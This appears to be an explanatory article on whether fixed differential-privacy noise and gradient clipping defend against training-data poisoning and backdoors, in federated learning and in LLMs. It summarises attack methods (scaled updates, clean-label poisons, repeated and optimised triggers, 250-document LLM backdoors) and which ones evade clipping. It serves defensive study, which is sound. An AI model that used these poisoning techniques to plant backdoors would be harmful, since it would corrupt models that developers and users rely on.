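# Why fixed noise does not stop training data poisoning, and what it costs in clean accuracy

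## Poisoned training data, federated learning and privacy noise

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker changes some training examples or adds new ones so that the trained model errs in a way the attacker wants. Attackers have many opportunities because developers gather data from places they do not control. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) gives the examples of anonymous web pages, spam filters that learn from incoming mail, and user devices that help to train a shared model.

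One proposed defence, differential privacy, comes from privacy research. It is a mathematical limit on how much the result of a computation can depend on any one person's data. Developers usually meet this limit by adding random noise during training. Because the noise blurs the influence of every example, it should also blur that of a poisoned one. In most of this work, the noise stays the same size throughout training. This fixed noise weakens some poisoning attacks but leaves others working, and it lowers the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs.

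### One round of federated learning

Most of the evidence comes from federated learning, a way of training a shared model without collecting the data in one place. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced it with mobile phones in mind, whose owners may not want to upload their photos and typed text. The phones or other devices, called clients, hold the data, and a central server holds the model.

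Training runs in rounds. At the start of round $t$ the server picks a random set of clients $S_t$ and sends them the current model, which is a long list of numbers (the weights) $w_t$. Each chosen client $k$ trains its copy on its own $n_k$ examples, often for several passes, and sends back the change in the weights, $\Delta_k$. This change is the client's update. The server then averages the updates, giving each client influence in proportion to its amount of data:

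$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k, \qquad n = \sum_{k \in S_t} n_k.$$

If ten clients with equal amounts of data take part, each one moves the shared model by a tenth of its update. The server sends the new model to the next set of clients, and the process repeats.

The server never sees the training examples, which protects the clients but also means the server cannot check for wrong labels or doctored images. A client with poisoned data takes part like any other and sends a poisoned update.

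An attacker who controls the client's software as well as its data can also rewrite the update. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) describes the crudest version, in which the attacker multiplies the update by ten if averaging will divide it by ten. Late in training the honest updates are small, so the shared model ends up close to the one the attacker prepared.

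### Kinds of poisoning

The simplest attack is label flipping, in which the attacker changes the labels of the images but not the images themselves. Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, tested it with 50 clients on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. In one experiment, the malicious clients relabelled dogs as cats. When 40% of the clients were malicious, the model recognised no dogs. Its overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%, because dogs make up just a tenth of the test images.

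A backdoor attack makes a model misbehave only when the input contains a trigger, a pattern the attacker chose. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) pasted a small image, such as a yellow square the size of a Post-it note, onto training pictures of stop signs and changed their labels to "speed limit". The trained models classified more than 90% of stop signs with the trigger as speed-limit signs. On signs without it, their average accuracy was between 87.1% and 90.2%, depending on the trigger, compared with 90.0% for a model with no backdoor. Sun and colleagues use "backdoor" more loosely, for any attack on a chosen sub-task. In their experiments, the attacker wanted the model to classify certain people's handwritten 7s as 1s, with no added pattern.

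Clean-label poisoning is harder to spot, because every label is correct. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, tested it on a classifier that separates dogs from fish. To make the model classify a particular fish as a dog, the attacker imperceptibly alters a photograph of a dog until the network's internal representation of it almost matches that of the fish. A human labeller still sees a dog. Training on this image shifts the boundary between the classes so that both the altered dog and the fish fall on the dog side. One poisoned image was enough in all 1,099 trials, and accuracy on other images fell by 0.2 percentage points on average. These trials favoured the attacker because the developer retrained only the last layer. When all the layers were trained, the attack needed about 50 poisoned images and succeeded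 at most 60% of the time.

These attacks are targeted, meaning the attacker wants the model to make particular errors and otherwise appear normal. An untargeted attack is meant to make the model worse everywhere. Sun and colleagues note that untargeted attacks are easier to detect because they lower overall performance, whereas a defender facing a targeted attack often does not know which inputs to check.

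### What differential privacy guarantees

The formal definition compares two runs of the same training procedure, on two datasets that differ in a single record. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, took a record to be one image with its label. A randomised procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets $D$ and $D'$ and every set $A$ of possible trained models,

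$$\Pr[M(D) \in A] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in A] + \delta.$$

The privacy budget is $\varepsilon$ (epsilon). A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy and usually more noise. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 1.1, so one record can raise the probability of any outcome by about a tenth. At $\varepsilon = 3$, a value used in several poisoning experiments, the factor is about 20. The $\delta$ term is a small allowance for failure, which Abadi and colleagues prefer to keep below one divided by the number of records.

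### DP-SGD, step by step

Neural networks ordinarily learn by stochastic gradient descent. At each step the procedure takes a small batch of examples and computes the gradient, a vector that shows how the error changes with each weight. It then moves the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error. Abadi and colleagues modified this procedure to make it differentially private, and the result, DP-SGD, is still the standard method: *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), a paper on verifying that a developer really did train privately, sets out the same steps. They are:

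1. Draw a random batch $B_t$ and compute the gradient $g_i$ of each example separately.
2. Clip each gradient. If its length exceeds the clipping bound $C$, scale it down to length $C$ and keep its direction; otherwise leave it alone.
3. Sum the clipped gradients.
4. Add Gaussian noise to the sum. In every coordinate the noise has mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma C$, where $\sigma$ (sigma) is the noise multiplier.
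5. Divide by the number of examples in the batch.
6. Move the weights against the result, by an amount that the learning rate $\eta_t$ sets.

In one line, with $\theta_t$ for the weights:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta_t}{|B_t|}\left(\sum_{i \in B_t} g_i \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\right) + z_t\right), \qquad z_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I).$$

With $C = 1$, $\sigma = 2$ and a batch of 100, a gradient of length 10 is shrunk to length 1, while one of length 0.5 is unchanged. After division by the batch size, each example contributes a vector of length at most 0.01, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.02 in every coordinate.

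*How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide, stresses that clipping must come before averaging, because clipping the average would limit only the batch as a whole and not each example. The noise is proportional to $C$ because $C$ is the most that one example can add to the sum.

Every step uses up some of the privacy budget, so the developer has to track the total. With batches of 1% of the data, $\sigma = 4$, $\delta = 10^{-5}$ and 10,000 steps, the accounting method of Abadi and colleagues gives an epsilon of about 1.26, compared with 9.34 from the best earlier method. The clipping bound $C$ does not affect epsilon, because a larger $C$ raises the limit on each example's contribution and the noise by the same proportion.

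Fixed noise means that $C$ and $\sigma$ keep their starting values throughout training, so their product, the standard deviation of the noise added to the sum, is constant too. The procedure still draws new random numbers at every step, the gradients still grow or shrink, and the learning rate may follow a schedule. The theory does not require the noise to stay constant. Abadi and colleagues pointed out that both parameters could vary from step to step, but used constant values in their own experiments. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) observed in *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning* that most later defences against poisoning also used constant values.

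### Who adds the noise, and how much

In federated learning, either the clients or the server can add the noise. With client-side noise, also called local differential privacy, each client runs DP-SGD on its own data before sending an update. The guarantee covers single records within a client's dataset, and clients need not trust the server with their exact updates. However, a malicious client can skip the noise step. In *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*, Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2020) found that the backdoor worked better when only the honest clients added noise than when nobody did. Presumably the noise weakened the honest updates that would otherwise have counteracted the backdoor.

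With server-side noise, or central differential privacy, clipping applies to each client's whole update, and the server adds noise once, to the average. McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017) developed this version in *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* for models that predict the next word on a phone keyboard. A user may type the same secret many times, so the researchers sought to protect everything a user had typed by comparing datasets that differ in all of one user's records. Clients have to trust the server, but an attacker cannot opt out of the noise it adds.

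The noise in the average also shrinks as more users take part. With about 5,000 users per round, the private model matched the 17.5% word-prediction accuracy of an ordinary model, but it needed roughly 60 times the computation.

The size of the noise can be set in two ways. A developer who wants privacy chooses epsilon and delta first, then calculates how much noise is needed to meet them. Sun and colleagues wanted only to stop attacks, so they clipped updates to length 5 and added a small amount of noise that proved sufficient in trials. They give its size as 0.025, which their text calls the variance and their figure labels sigma. They called this method "weak" differential privacy. Naseri and colleagues explain that it offers no meaningful privacy because every round uses up more of the privacy budget and nobody caps the total, so epsilon becomes very large. The weak privacy guarantee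 is a poor measure of how well the noise works against an attacker.

### Two measurements

A test of such a defence needs to measure both attack success rate and clean accuracy. Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs for which the model gives the attacker's chosen answer. Clean accuracy is the share of benign queries that the model answers correctly. A query is benign if it carries no trigger and is not a target of the attack.

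Clean accuracy alone does not reveal the attack. A developer who tested Gu and colleagues' sign reader on ordinary photographs would have found nothing wrong with it. The attack success rate alone can make a ruined model look safe. If noise reduces a ten-class image classifier to random guessing, it gives the attacker's answer on one triggered image in ten. An attack success rate of 10% looks like a good defence, but the model is also wrong on nine ordinary images in ten. If the model instead gave one answer for every input, and that answer was not the attacker's, the attack success rate would be zero. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Privacy My Cloak*, warn of a related case, in which a defence achieves a low rate by discarding both honest and poisoned updates.

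Real defences fall between these extremes. Naseri and colleagues trained a model to read handwritten digits with one attacker in every round. Without a defence, the backdoor worked on about 88% of triggered images, and the model read 92% of ordinary digits correctly. Server-side noise at $\varepsilon = 3$ cut the backdoor's success rate to about 6% and accuracy on ordinary digits to 78%. (They define the success rate as the share of triggered images that the model misclassifies, which would include ordinary mistakes. But a model that misreads 22% of ordinary digits is unlikely to misread only 6% of triggered ones, so they probably counted only images given the attacker's label.) An earlier study, *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), also found that clipping and noise strong enough to stop the backdoor greatly reduced accuracy on the main task.

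### Why privacy noise might stop poisoning

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can influence the trained model, whether that record is an ordinary photograph or one an attacker built to do harm. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) based their defence in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* on this property, reasoning that a model that depends little on any one record should depend little on a poisoned one.

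Suppose training on clean data has a 1% chance of producing a model that misreads a particular stop sign. If the attacker adds one record and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that chance can rise to about 1.1%, ignoring delta. At $\varepsilon = 3$, it can rise to about 20%. Attackers usually poison more than one record. Each malicious client in Tolpegin and colleagues' experiment held about a hundred mislabelled dog images, and Ma and colleagues showed that the protection weakens as the number of poisoned records grows.

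## What a privacy guarantee promises against poisoned examples

A limit on the influence of one record also gives a limit for several. Start with a clean dataset $D_0$ and poison it one record at a time, producing $D_1$, $D_2$ and so on up to $D_k$. Each dataset differs from the previous one in a single record, so each step can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. After $k$ steps, ignoring delta,

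$$\Pr[M(D_k) \in A] \le e^{k\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D_0) \in A].$$

This property is called group privacy. If the guarantee covers only adding and removing records, altering a record counts as two changes, a removal and an addition. Delta also grows, by a factor of $(e^{k\varepsilon}-1)/(e^{\varepsilon}-1)$, which is about 86 for five records at $\varepsilon = 1$.

Let $A$ be the set of models on which an attack succeeds. As in the stop-sign example, suppose that private training on clean data produces a model in $A$ 1% of the time. The table gives the highest success rate that the inequality allows.

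| Poisoned records | $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | $\varepsilon = 1$ | $\varepsilon = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 2.7% | 20% |
| 2 | 1.2% | 7.4% | no limit |
| 4 | 1.5% | 55% | no limit |
| 5 | 1.6% | no limit | no limit |
| 20 | 7.4% | no limit | no limit |
| 46 | 99.5% | no limit | no limit |
| 47 | no limit | no limit | no limit |

The upper bound on the attack's chance of success is uninformative once it exceeds 100%, which happens at 5 poisoned records for $\varepsilon = 1$ and at 47 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$. A little protection remains because the inequality also applies to the attack's chance of failure. That chance is 99% without poison, and five poisoned records at $\varepsilon = 1$ can divide it by at most 148, so the attack must still fail at least about 0.7% of the time.

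### How far an attacker can get

Some attacks succeed by degrees. To cover them, Ma and colleagues gave the attacker a cost function $C$, which is low when the trained model is close to what the attacker wants. It might measure the model's error on chosen inputs that carry the attacker's labels. Since the noise makes the trained model random, the attacker tries to minimise the average cost, $J(D) = \mathbb{E}[C(M(D))]$. The attacker knows the training data, the training method and the distribution of the noise, but not the random numbers drawn. For a cost that is never negative, an attacker who changes at most $k$ records to turn $D$ into $\tilde{D}$ faces the limit

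$$J(\tilde{D}) \ge e^{-k\varepsilon} J(D).$$

The proof starts with one record. The average of a non-negative quantity equals the area under its tail probabilities:

$$J(D) = \int_0^\infty \Pr[C(M(D)) > a]\,da.$$

Changing one record can reduce each of these probabilities by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, so it can reduce the area by at most the same factor. Repeating the argument $k$ times gives the theorem.

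An attacker who wants to divide the cost by $\tau$ must therefore change at least $\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\tau$ records, rounded up. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, halving the cost takes at least 7 records and cutting it to a tenth takes at least 24. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the minimums are 1 and 3. If the clean cost is above zero, pure $\varepsilon$-privacy also prevents the attacker from reducing it to zero. With a non-zero delta the protection is weaker, and the theorem no longer rules out a cost of zero.

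Ma and colleagues also built attacks to see how close a real attacker could come to this limit. They attacked simple regression models trained with two privacy methods other than DP-SGD. Objective perturbation adds a random term to the function that training minimises, while output perturbation trains the model normally and adds noise to the result. The attacks select $k$ records and adjust them by gradient descent to lower the attacker's cost function.

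One test used data on 310 orthopaedic patients, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The attacker wanted the model to classify ten patients with abnormal vertebrae as normal. Under both kinds of noise, an attack with up to 100 poisoned records brought the attacker's average loss below 0.69, the value for a model that gives both answers equal odds. In another test, at $\varepsilon = 1$, altering 100 of 1,598 wine records pushed the predicted quality of a very poor wine towards the top of the scale.

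Smaller attacks had less effect, and poisoning ten points in an artificial dataset of 317 did not reduce the cost much. The larger attacks also fell well short of the theoretical limit. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, 100 poisoned records could in theory divide the cost by about 22,000. Ma and colleagues suggest that a tighter limit may exist, because the theorem uses only the privacy guarantee and does not account for how the particular model learns. They also suggest that their attacks may have been weaker than the best possible ones. When the bound is empty, therefore, the guarantee no longer rules the attack out, but experiments are needed to show whether the attack works.

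### The case of 250 documents

Epsilon would have to be very small to protect a modern language model from poisoning. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (short pieces of text). Roughly 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor, and the number needed hardly changed with the size of the dataset.

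Group privacy also depends on the number of poisoned records and not on their share of the data. If each document counts as one record and the attack would succeed 1% of the time without poison, the bound for 250 documents stays below 100% only if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\ln 100}{250} \approx 0.018.$$

At that level, one document can raise the probability of any outcome by less than 2%. Even so, the bound would barely rule out an attack that always succeeds. Limiting the attack's success rate to 10% would require an epsilon of about 0.009. These figures describe only the provable protection. The models were trained without privacy noise, so the experiments do not show whether 250 documents would also defeat a private model.

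A large dataset makes a small epsilon easier to reach, because the noise has less effect on an average over more examples. But the developer has to choose epsilon without knowing how many documents an attacker has planted.

### Which model the bound starts from

The 1% in these examples is the attack's success rate on a private model trained on clean data. An ordinary model, trained without clipping or noise, might make the same error far less often. Group privacy does not limit how much these two rates differ, and the difference can only be measured by testing the private model against an ordinary one.

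The number of poisoned records the bound covers also depends on how often the model gives the attacker's answer without poison. Suppose the noise makes the model so inaccurate that this happens 10% of the time. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the bound then stops limiting the attacker at three poisoned records instead of five. More noise strengthens the bound by lowering epsilon, but it can also weaken it by raising the model's error rate without poison.

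### Certificates in federated learning

The same trade-off appears in certified robustness, a proof that no attack of a given size can change a particular prediction. Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, derived such proofs from differential privacy. Their method trains many models on the same data with fresh noise each time, averages their confidence in each class and predicts the class with the highest average.

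Call the average confidence in the top class $F_A$ and in the runner-up $F_B$. Ignoring delta, $k$ attackers can at worst divide $F_A$ by $e^{k\varepsilon}$ and multiply $F_B$ by the same factor. The top class therefore stays ahead as long as $F_A/F_B > e^{2k\varepsilon}$, which means that $k$ must be smaller than

$$K = \frac{1}{2\varepsilon}\ln\frac{F_A}{F_B}.$$

At $\varepsilon = 0.63$, confidences of 0.9 and 0.1 give $K \approx 1.7$, so the prediction is safe against one attacker. With 0.99 and 0.01, $K$ is about 3.6 and the prediction is safe against three. A smaller $\varepsilon$ raises $K$ directly, but the extra noise brings the two confidences closer together, which lowers $K$, so the best $\varepsilon$ is an intermediate value.

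The meaning of $K$ depends on who adds the noise. If the server adds it, the guarantee is per client, so $K$ is the number of malicious clients, whatever they do to their records or updates. If the clients add it, the guarantee is per record, and $K$ is the number of poisoned examples. In this second case, Xie and colleagues assume that attackers change only their data and still add the noise.

A per-client guarantee also protects single records at the same epsilon, but a per-record guarantee is weaker for a client with many records. If a client holds 100 records, a per-record epsilon of 0.36 becomes 36 for the whole client under group privacy, and $e^{36}$ is far too large to limit anything.

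Most of the experiments used only two classes. The table shows results for telling handwritten 0s from 1s, and photos of aeroplanes from photos of birds. The per-client tests had 200 clients and the per-record test had ten.

| Task | Protection | $\varepsilon$ | Poisons certified | Clean accuracy | Without privacy noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | per client | 0.63 | about 4 clients | 97.4% | 99.7% |
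| Digits | per record | 0.36 | about 12 records | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Photographs | per client | 0.24 | 2 clients | 73.1% | 81.9% |

The figures for digits are the largest numbers of clients certified for any test image, so many images had weaker certificates. For photographs, an epsilon of 0.24 left the most images both correctly classified and certified against two clients. Xie and colleagues mention about five clients for digits at an epsilon near 0.4, where clean accuracy was 89%. That does not fit their finding that an epsilon of 0.63 certified the most clients, but the number of clients is small either way.

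Harder tasks lost more accuracy in exchange for their certificates. For photographs, the largest certified number of poisoned examples came at $\varepsilon = 0.145$, where clean accuracy was only 64.4% and guessing would give about 50%. For classifying tweets as positive or negative, the best $\varepsilon$ was about 0.22. Accuracy at nearly the same setting was 55.3%, down from 64.3% without noise.

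Delta matters here as well. The full formula is

$$K = \frac{1}{2\varepsilon}\ln\frac{F_A(e^{\varepsilon}-1)+\delta}{F_B(e^{\varepsilon}-1)+\delta}.$$

The per-client tests on digits used $\delta = 0.0029$. At $\varepsilon = 0.63$, $K$ would be only about 4.5 even with complete confidence in one class.

Computing the certificates also weakens privacy. Xie and colleagues estimated the confidences by averaging over 1,000 models, all trained on the same data. By simple addition, 1,000 runs at $\varepsilon = 0.63$ have a total epsilon of 630. The poisoning certificate still holds because it depends on the epsilon of a single run, but the clients' privacy guarantee is practically gone. Training fewer models would preserve more privacy but make the estimates less certain.

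Xie and colleagues also extended Ma and colleagues' cost theorem from records to clients, and compared the theoretical limit with the cost measured in real attacks. The two were close when there were few attackers, but differed more as the number of attackers grew. In these tests, the limit always improved as epsilon fell, because it measures only the attacker's cost, not clean accuracy.

### Tighter certificates from 2026

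Group privacy is pessimistic because it assumes that every poisoned record has its worst possible effect and that these effects all fall on the same models. Saxena and colleagues instead calculate the effect of $R$ poisoned records directly in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026). They replace the single (epsilon, delta) pair with a privacy profile, which gives the smallest valid delta for every epsilon. They compute the profile of one DP-SGD step and combine the steps numerically.

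This calculation must account for the combined size of the poisoned gradients. If each of $R$ records can contribute a gradient of length $C$, their sum can have length $RC$. Saxena and colleagues found that a 2023 method by Liu and colleagues had left the limit at $C$ however many records the attacker poisoned, so its certificates overstated the protection.

Their experiments on CIFAR-10 show how much the direct method gains. They trained with $\sigma = 3$, $C = 1$ and batches averaging 128 of the 50,000 images, for eight passes through the data, or about 3,125 steps. At such settings, they observed, DP-SGD behaves much like a simple addition of Gaussian noise. With $p$ for the attack's success rate without poison, $\gamma$ for the share of the data in each batch, $T$ for the number of steps and $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution, the highest possible success rate is then roughly

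$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) + \frac{R\,\gamma\sqrt{T}}{\sigma}\right).$$

Under the same approximation, epsilon is about 0.15 at $\delta = 10^{-5}$. Starting from $p = 1\%$, group privacy gives no useful limit at about 30 poisoned records, while the direct calculation still limits the attack's chance of success to just under 20%. That limit reaches 50% at about 49 records and 99% at just under 100. The direct calculation therefore extends the guarantee to several times as many poisoned records, but 250 would still be far too many at this noise level.

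A backdoor attacker changes the test input as well as the training data. For an image containing the trigger, group privacy guarantees only that poisoning is unlikely to change the answer a private model trained on clean data would give for it. That answer may already be wrong, because the trigger alters the image. Saxena and colleagues therefore also add noise to each test input and combine the two guarantees. The resulting certificate covers a limited number of poisoned records together with a trigger that changes the image by a limited amount. As in the federated work, the developer has to train many models to calculate the certificate, and the noise can lower accuracy.

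Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, add noise to the training examples and their labels instead of the gradients, and train on random subsets of the data. Their certificates can account for how much the attacker can alter each example, which makes them useful against attacks that rely on small, hidden changes. A DP-SGD guarantee does not distinguish between a slightly altered photograph and an entirely invented one, because each counts as one record.

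## Clipping and noise: what each does to a poisoned gradient

The privacy guarantee covers clipping and noise together, so it does not show which of them stops a given attack. Clipping limits the length of a poisoned gradient and leaves its direction unchanged. Noise obscures the direction, but it averages to zero, so it does not cancel a push that the attacker repeats over many rounds.

### How poisoned gradients differ

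Clipping helps only if poisoned gradients tend to be longer than clean ones. Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested this on small greyscale images of clothing in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020). They laid images of coats over images of dresses, labelled the blends "dress" and added 100 of them to a training set of 10,800 images of dresses and coats. The blends had longer gradients than the clean images, and the two sets of gradients pointed in partly opposite directions. The difference in length was larger when they added the blends in a later round of retraining, because the model already fitted the clean images and the gradients from those images had become small.

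A backdoor behaved differently. Hong and colleagues put a white square in the corner of 1% of the images and labelled them all as coats. The gradients from these images also started out much longer than the clean ones, but they shrank as the model learned the trigger and ended up nearly at right angles to the clean gradients. Clipping therefore acts on such a backdoor mainly while the model is learning it. The nearly right angle also suggests that training on clean images does little to undo the backdoor.

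### One large push or many small ones

Clipping works best against an attacker who relies on one large update. However much a malicious client scales up its update, clipping limits its length to $C$, so it has no more influence than an honest update of that length.

*BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested clipping without noise on CIFAR-10, with 100 clients, ten of them malicious. In one attack, the malicious clients took part in a single round and scaled up their updates to replace the shared model. In the others, they poisoned their updates whenever the server picked them over 300 rounds. The table shows the average attack success rate over the last 30 rounds of the attack.

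| Attack | No defence | Clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled updates in one round | 99.4% | 0.0% |
| Repeated, fixed trigger | 58.2% | 48.9% |
| Repeated, trigger split among the attackers | 37.8% | 9.5% |
| Repeated, unusual images instead of a trigger | 46.6% | 46.8% |
| Repeated, optimised trigger (A3FL) | 96.9% | 90.0% |
| Repeated, optimised trigger (IBA) | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Clipping stopped the scaled attack completely but had little effect on most of the repeated ones. On a set of handwritten characters, the fixed trigger worked slightly more often with clipping (66.9%) than without it (65.2%). The IBA result is partly due to the trigger exploiting weaknesses that the model already has. Dao and colleagues saw success rates of up to 60% with optimised triggers before any poisoning began. Limiting the updates cannot remove that part of the attack.

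Attackers can also combine their updates within a round. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (2021) describes this as a relaxation of the clipping bound, because if the server clips each update to length $\eta$ before summing, $M$ poisoned clients can together contribute a vector of length $M\eta$. If the server clips only the sum, a single poisoned client can determine the sum's direction by sending a large enough update.

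### A simplified model of the noise

A simplified example shows how much noise is needed to hide a repeated push. Suppose 100 clients, two of them malicious, take part in each of 100 rounds. The shared model has a million parameters. The server clips every update to length $C$, sums the updates and adds noise with a multiplier of 1, which gives the noise a standard deviation of $C$ in every coordinate. Both malicious clients push in the same direction every round, with updates of the full length $C$.

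*Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) describes the trained model as the starting model plus the sum of all the steps, so the poison and the noise can be added up separately. The poison contributes $2C$ along the attack direction each round, or $200C$ after 100 rounds. The noise along that direction is sometimes positive and sometimes negative, so it partly cancels out. Its variances add up to $100C^2$, which gives a standard deviation of $10C$, one twentieth of the poison it should hide.

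In general, with $k$ attackers, $T$ rounds and a noise multiplier $\sigma$,

$$\frac{\text{poison}}{\text{noise along the attack direction}} = \frac{kTC}{\sigma C\sqrt{T}} = \frac{k\sqrt{T}}{\sigma}.$$

Raising the multiplier to 20 makes the two equal. But the attack direction is unknown, so the server has to add the same noise in all million directions. The total length of the noise over $d$ directions is about $\sigma C\sqrt{dT}$. The 98 honest clients can move the model by at most $98 \times 100 \times C = 9{,}800C$, and they reach that only if they all push the same way in every round.

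| | Multiplier 1 | Multiplier 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Poison along the attack direction | up to $200C$ | up to $200C$ |
| Noise along the attack direction | about $10C$ | about $200C$ |
| Noise over all directions | about $10{,}000C$ | about $200{,}000C$ |
| Honest progress | at most $9{,}800C$ | at most $9{,}800C$ |

Averaging over the clients divides all these figures by the same number. If the malicious clients took part in only one round, their push would be $2C$, and the accumulated noise of $10C$ would hide it even at a noise multiplier of 1.

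The ratio of poison to noise also determines what limit the developer can prove on the attack's success rate. Suppose the attack would succeed 1% of the time without the two malicious clients. At a multiplier of 20, the ratio is 1, and the Gaussian formula for DP-SGD limits the success rate to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(0.01) + 1)$, or about 9%. At a multiplier of 1, the ratio is 20 and the formula gives no useful limit.

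By these figures, private training looks hopeless, since even at a multiplier of 1 the noise is longer than all the honest progress. It can work because the harm depends on how sensitive the loss (the model's error on the training data) is to movement in random directions. Near a good model, random noise with standard deviation $s$ in every coordinate raises the loss by roughly

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,s^2 \sum_{j=1}^{d} \lambda_j,$$

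where $\lambda_j$ is the curvature of the loss in direction $j$. If the loss is nearly flat in most directions, most of the noise does no harm. Suppose that only 100 of the million directions matter. The noise in those directions has a length of about $100C$ at a multiplier of 1 and $2{,}000C$ at a multiplier of 20, both well below the largest possible honest progress. Later honest updates also correct some of the noise in the directions that matter.

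Honest updates can also counteract the poison, an effect the model does not include, but this correction may be slow. In Dao and colleagues' undefended test with a fixed trigger, the backdoor's success rate stayed above 50% for 263 of the 300 rounds after the attack ended.

The calculation also assumes that the server adds the noise, so attackers cannot skip it, and that the noise is independent across rounds. Pillutla and colleagues describe methods in which later noise cancels part of the earlier noise. These methods can improve accuracy at the same level of privacy, but they do not remove any of the poison.

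### Clipping and noise against attacks on overall accuracy

Hong and colleagues then varied clipping and noise separately. They measured the damage done by both attacks and defences as the relative accuracy drop, which is the loss of accuracy divided by the clean model's accuracy. If a model falls from 80% to 72%, for example, the relative drop is 0.1.

Their first test used random label flipping on the dresses and coats. With poison equal to 40% of the clean data, the relative drop was 0.028 without a defence and 0.011 with a clipping bound of 4.0. Clipping removed more than half of the damage, but the damage was small, so accuracy rose by less than two percentage points. Tighter bounds of 1.0 and 0.1 did no better. Adding noise gave worse results than clipping alone, even with multipliers of at most 0.1.

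*Understanding Clipping In Zeroth-Order Optimization*, a later study from 2026, supports the finding on clipping. It examines a training method that estimates gradients from changes in the loss instead of calculating them directly. Clipping without privacy noise made training more robust to random mislabelling, because the mislabelled examples had larger gradient estimates and were clipped more often. The advantage disappeared when half the labels were wrong, because clean and mislabelled examples then behaved alike and clipping no longer favoured the clean ones.

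Clipping failed against a stronger attack that Steinhardt, Koh and Liang published in 2017. The attack caused a relative drop of 0.178 without a defence and 0.217 with a clipping bound of 2.0. Looser bounds did not help, and neither did noise. The 4,320 poisoned examples consisted of 3,970 copies of one coat image and 350 copies of two dress images. Identical images have identical gradients, so thousands of clipped copies still push in the same direction. Hong and colleagues found that the model's boundary first formed around these few images and then shifted only slightly to fit the clean data. They considered the attack unrealistic, and a simple search for duplicates would probably expose it.

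### One poison and several

For targeted attacks, Hong and colleagues used the clean-label method of Shafahi and colleagues. They trained a model on clean data, then retrained it with poison in the training set and checked whether it misclassified a chosen target. They attacked up to 100 targets for each model and tried many candidate poisons for each one.

With one poison at a time and no defence, the attack succeeded on 46.58% of targets for a simple linear classifier of shopping records and 50% for an image network trained on CIFAR-10. The table shows the results with a defence.

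| Data | Success with clipping | Relative accuracy drop | Success with clipping and noise | Relative accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping records | 9.33% | under 0.1 | 8.97% | under 0.1 |
| Clothing pictures | 1.33% | 0.04 | 0% | under 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 21.00% | 0.48 | 21.21% | 0.15 |

Clipping alone provided most of the protection against poisoning. The comparison with clipping plus noise is not exact, because the clipping bounds differed. For shopping records, the bound was 0.1 without noise and 4.0 with a noise multiplier of 0.01. A looser bound probably also explains why the CIFAR-10 model lost less accuracy with noise than without it, since noise normally lowers accuracy when the bound is the same.

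Clipping did not stop attacks that used several poisons together. On the shopping records, the attack succeeded on more than 94% of targets at every clipping bound. Tightening the bound from 8.0 to 0.1 raised the average number of poisons needed from 1.08 to 5.43, with a relative drop in accuracy of only 0.011. This makes the attack harder, but five poisons are still few in a training set of 10,000 records.

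Clipping applies to each gradient separately, so if five poisons in a batch push the same way, their combined push can be five times the clipping bound. Lowering the bound stops helping once it is below the length of nearly every gradient, because it then shrinks clean and poisoned gradients in the same proportion and the poison keeps its share of the total. This probably explains why an 80-fold reduction in the bound raised the number of poisons needed only fivefold, and why Hong and colleagues found no further benefit below 0.1.

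Noise stopped nearly all of the attacks, but the models also lost most of their accuracy. With a clipping bound of 4.0 and a noise multiplier of 0.4, the attack's success rate against the linear classifier fell to 7.14%, and the successful attacks needed 27.5 poisons on average. The relative accuracy drop was 0.748, which would take a model from 80% accuracy to about 20%. For a small neural network on the same data, a noise multiplier of 1.0 reduced the attack's success rate to zero, with a relative accuracy drop of 0.612.

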